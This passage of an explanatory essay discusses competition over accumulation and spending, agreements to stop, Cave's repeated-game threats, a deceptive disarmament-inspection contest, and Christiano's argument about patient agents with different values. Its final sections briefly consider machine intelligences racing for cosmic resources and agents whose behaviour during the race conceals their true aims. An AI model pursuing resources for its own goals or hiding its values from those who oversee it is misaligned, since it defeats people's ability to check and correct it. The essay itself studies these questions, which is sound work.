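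Insecure holdings can therefore lead to too much saving or too little, depending on whether an extra unit of stock protects the rest. A family that keeps gold in a house without a lock has good reason to spend it before thieves come, but if the gold can pay for guards, the family has reason to collect more. In the threefold example, rivals save because size is their only defence. Rivals catch fish instead of leaving them in the sea because uncaught fish give them no such protection.

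Real competitors may face a mixture of the two. *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Cooperation* (Eggert, Itaya and Mino, 2008) models agents who divide their effort between producing and taking from a common pool. The model has more than one equilibrium, so the same conditions may lead to different amounts of conflict.

### Agreements to stop

Amir and Nannerup found that the fishing countries would show full restraint if each had to commit in advance to a complete list of future catches. Fish left by one country would then no longer increase the other's catch, and neither country could gain by changing only its own list. Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could use this by making fishers announce their plans and penalising departures from them. The result holds only if the shared stock grows predictably and is the only link between the fishers. Day and Taylor's plants also follow schedules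 fixed in advance, but they still waste growth because each plant's size directly slows its neighbours.

Countries can also restrain each other by threats. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) analyses strategies that depend on past play. Each country keeps to a smaller catch as long as the other does, and after any breach both permanently return to the catch they would take as rivals. With α = 0.8, this threat can sustain full cooperation if each country values the next season at more than about 52% of the present one. The patient agents that survive long competition should therefore find such an agreement easier to keep. But the threat has to be credible, and after a breach both countries would do better to forgive it and start again. Cave also considers agreements that would survive this renegotiation.

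Rivals could enforce an agreement to stop accumulating by threatening to start again, if everyone could see a breach in time. Assadi names hidden information and the difficulty of making binding commitments as the main obstacles to coordination between rivals. He gives the example of a 2015 programming contest on nuclear disarmament, in which contestants had to write an inspection program that looked honest but would accept fake warheads as real. A state could then get credit for dismantling the fakes while keeping its weapons. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead.

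Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts we can count on this, because learned systems may find their code no easier to read than we find our brains. A world government could enforce an agreement even if the parties didn't trust each other, but he warns that it might become a tyranny with no outside rival to challenge it.

### Security that lasts only for one stage

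Assadi considers three ways out of competition in turn: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, and defence that is much easier than attack. He argues that if none of them comes about, competition will take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Someone who gives each a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the probability of this outcome at 12.5% or more. At 80% for each, the figure is 0.8%. These figures assume that there is no other way out and that any arrangement, once reached, lasts.

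History gives some reason to doubt that it would last. Farming supported more people on the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers gradually displaced hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were less healthy. Assadi suggests that hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans could keep their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them, a protection that ended when ships improved.

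Competition for space might also come in stages, first for one planet, then for the energy of its star, and then for other stars. An agent might conclude that growth was over when its planet was full and spend half its stock. If a way to use the star's energy then appeared, the agent would enter the new race with half its rival's resources. If both grew at the same rate, it would stay half the rival's size. If the first to build enough collectors could shut out everyone else, the agent might get nothing.

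A later contest matters less if settlers are out of reach. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of space will isolate groups of galaxies, so settlers who held their region until then would be permanently safe from outsiders, though they could still compete with one another.

### Patient agents with different values

A group might therefore compete as hard as its rivals until it is safe and then act on its values. Assadi traces this idea to Carl Shulman in 2012 and an elaboration by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano argues that natural selection need not favour selfishness. Suppose one person wants a universe full of happy people and another wants it full of copies of himself. The first would be foolish to spend her resources on happiness while the second expanded unchecked. Like him, she should survive, gather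 resources and defend them, or else join with others to stop him, and use her share later, so the two may behave much the same during the race.

On this account, selection favours patience. Investors who wait accumulate more, and people who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it. Christiano expects the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years to have the most influence then. In Blume and Easley's market models, selection also favours patient savers with accurate beliefs.

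Christiano gives two reasons why evolution hasn't worked this way. Animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so they compete well only if their immediate drives push them to, and parents can't pass on their values exactly. Organisations have similar problems, since those that value expansion for its own sake expand more easily, and new staff gradually change a foundation's aims. He thinks machine intelligences might remove both obstacles, because their makers could choose the next generation's values directly.

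A commenter on the essay objected that systems with stable, far-sighted values might be less efficient than cruder competitors and lose to them before their foresight mattered. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it wins an irreversible victory first. He conceded that values could change during a transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance that people would handle this well at between 50% and 90%. The objection is serious because, as long as reinvestment remains the best policy, a lineage that reinvests everything doesn't need to reason about the future.

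Christiano's argument applies mainly to agents whose returns to spending don't diminish steeply, since agents whose returns do may do best to spend from the first day. Some of the agents that accumulate may want growth for its own sake and never intend to stop. They can't harm those who start spending if growth has ended and holdings are secure, but they make stopping unsafe if growth continues. During the race, they may have behaved exactly like an agent that plans to spend, so anyone considering an agreement to stop would have to check what each agent holds rather than infer its values from past behaviour.
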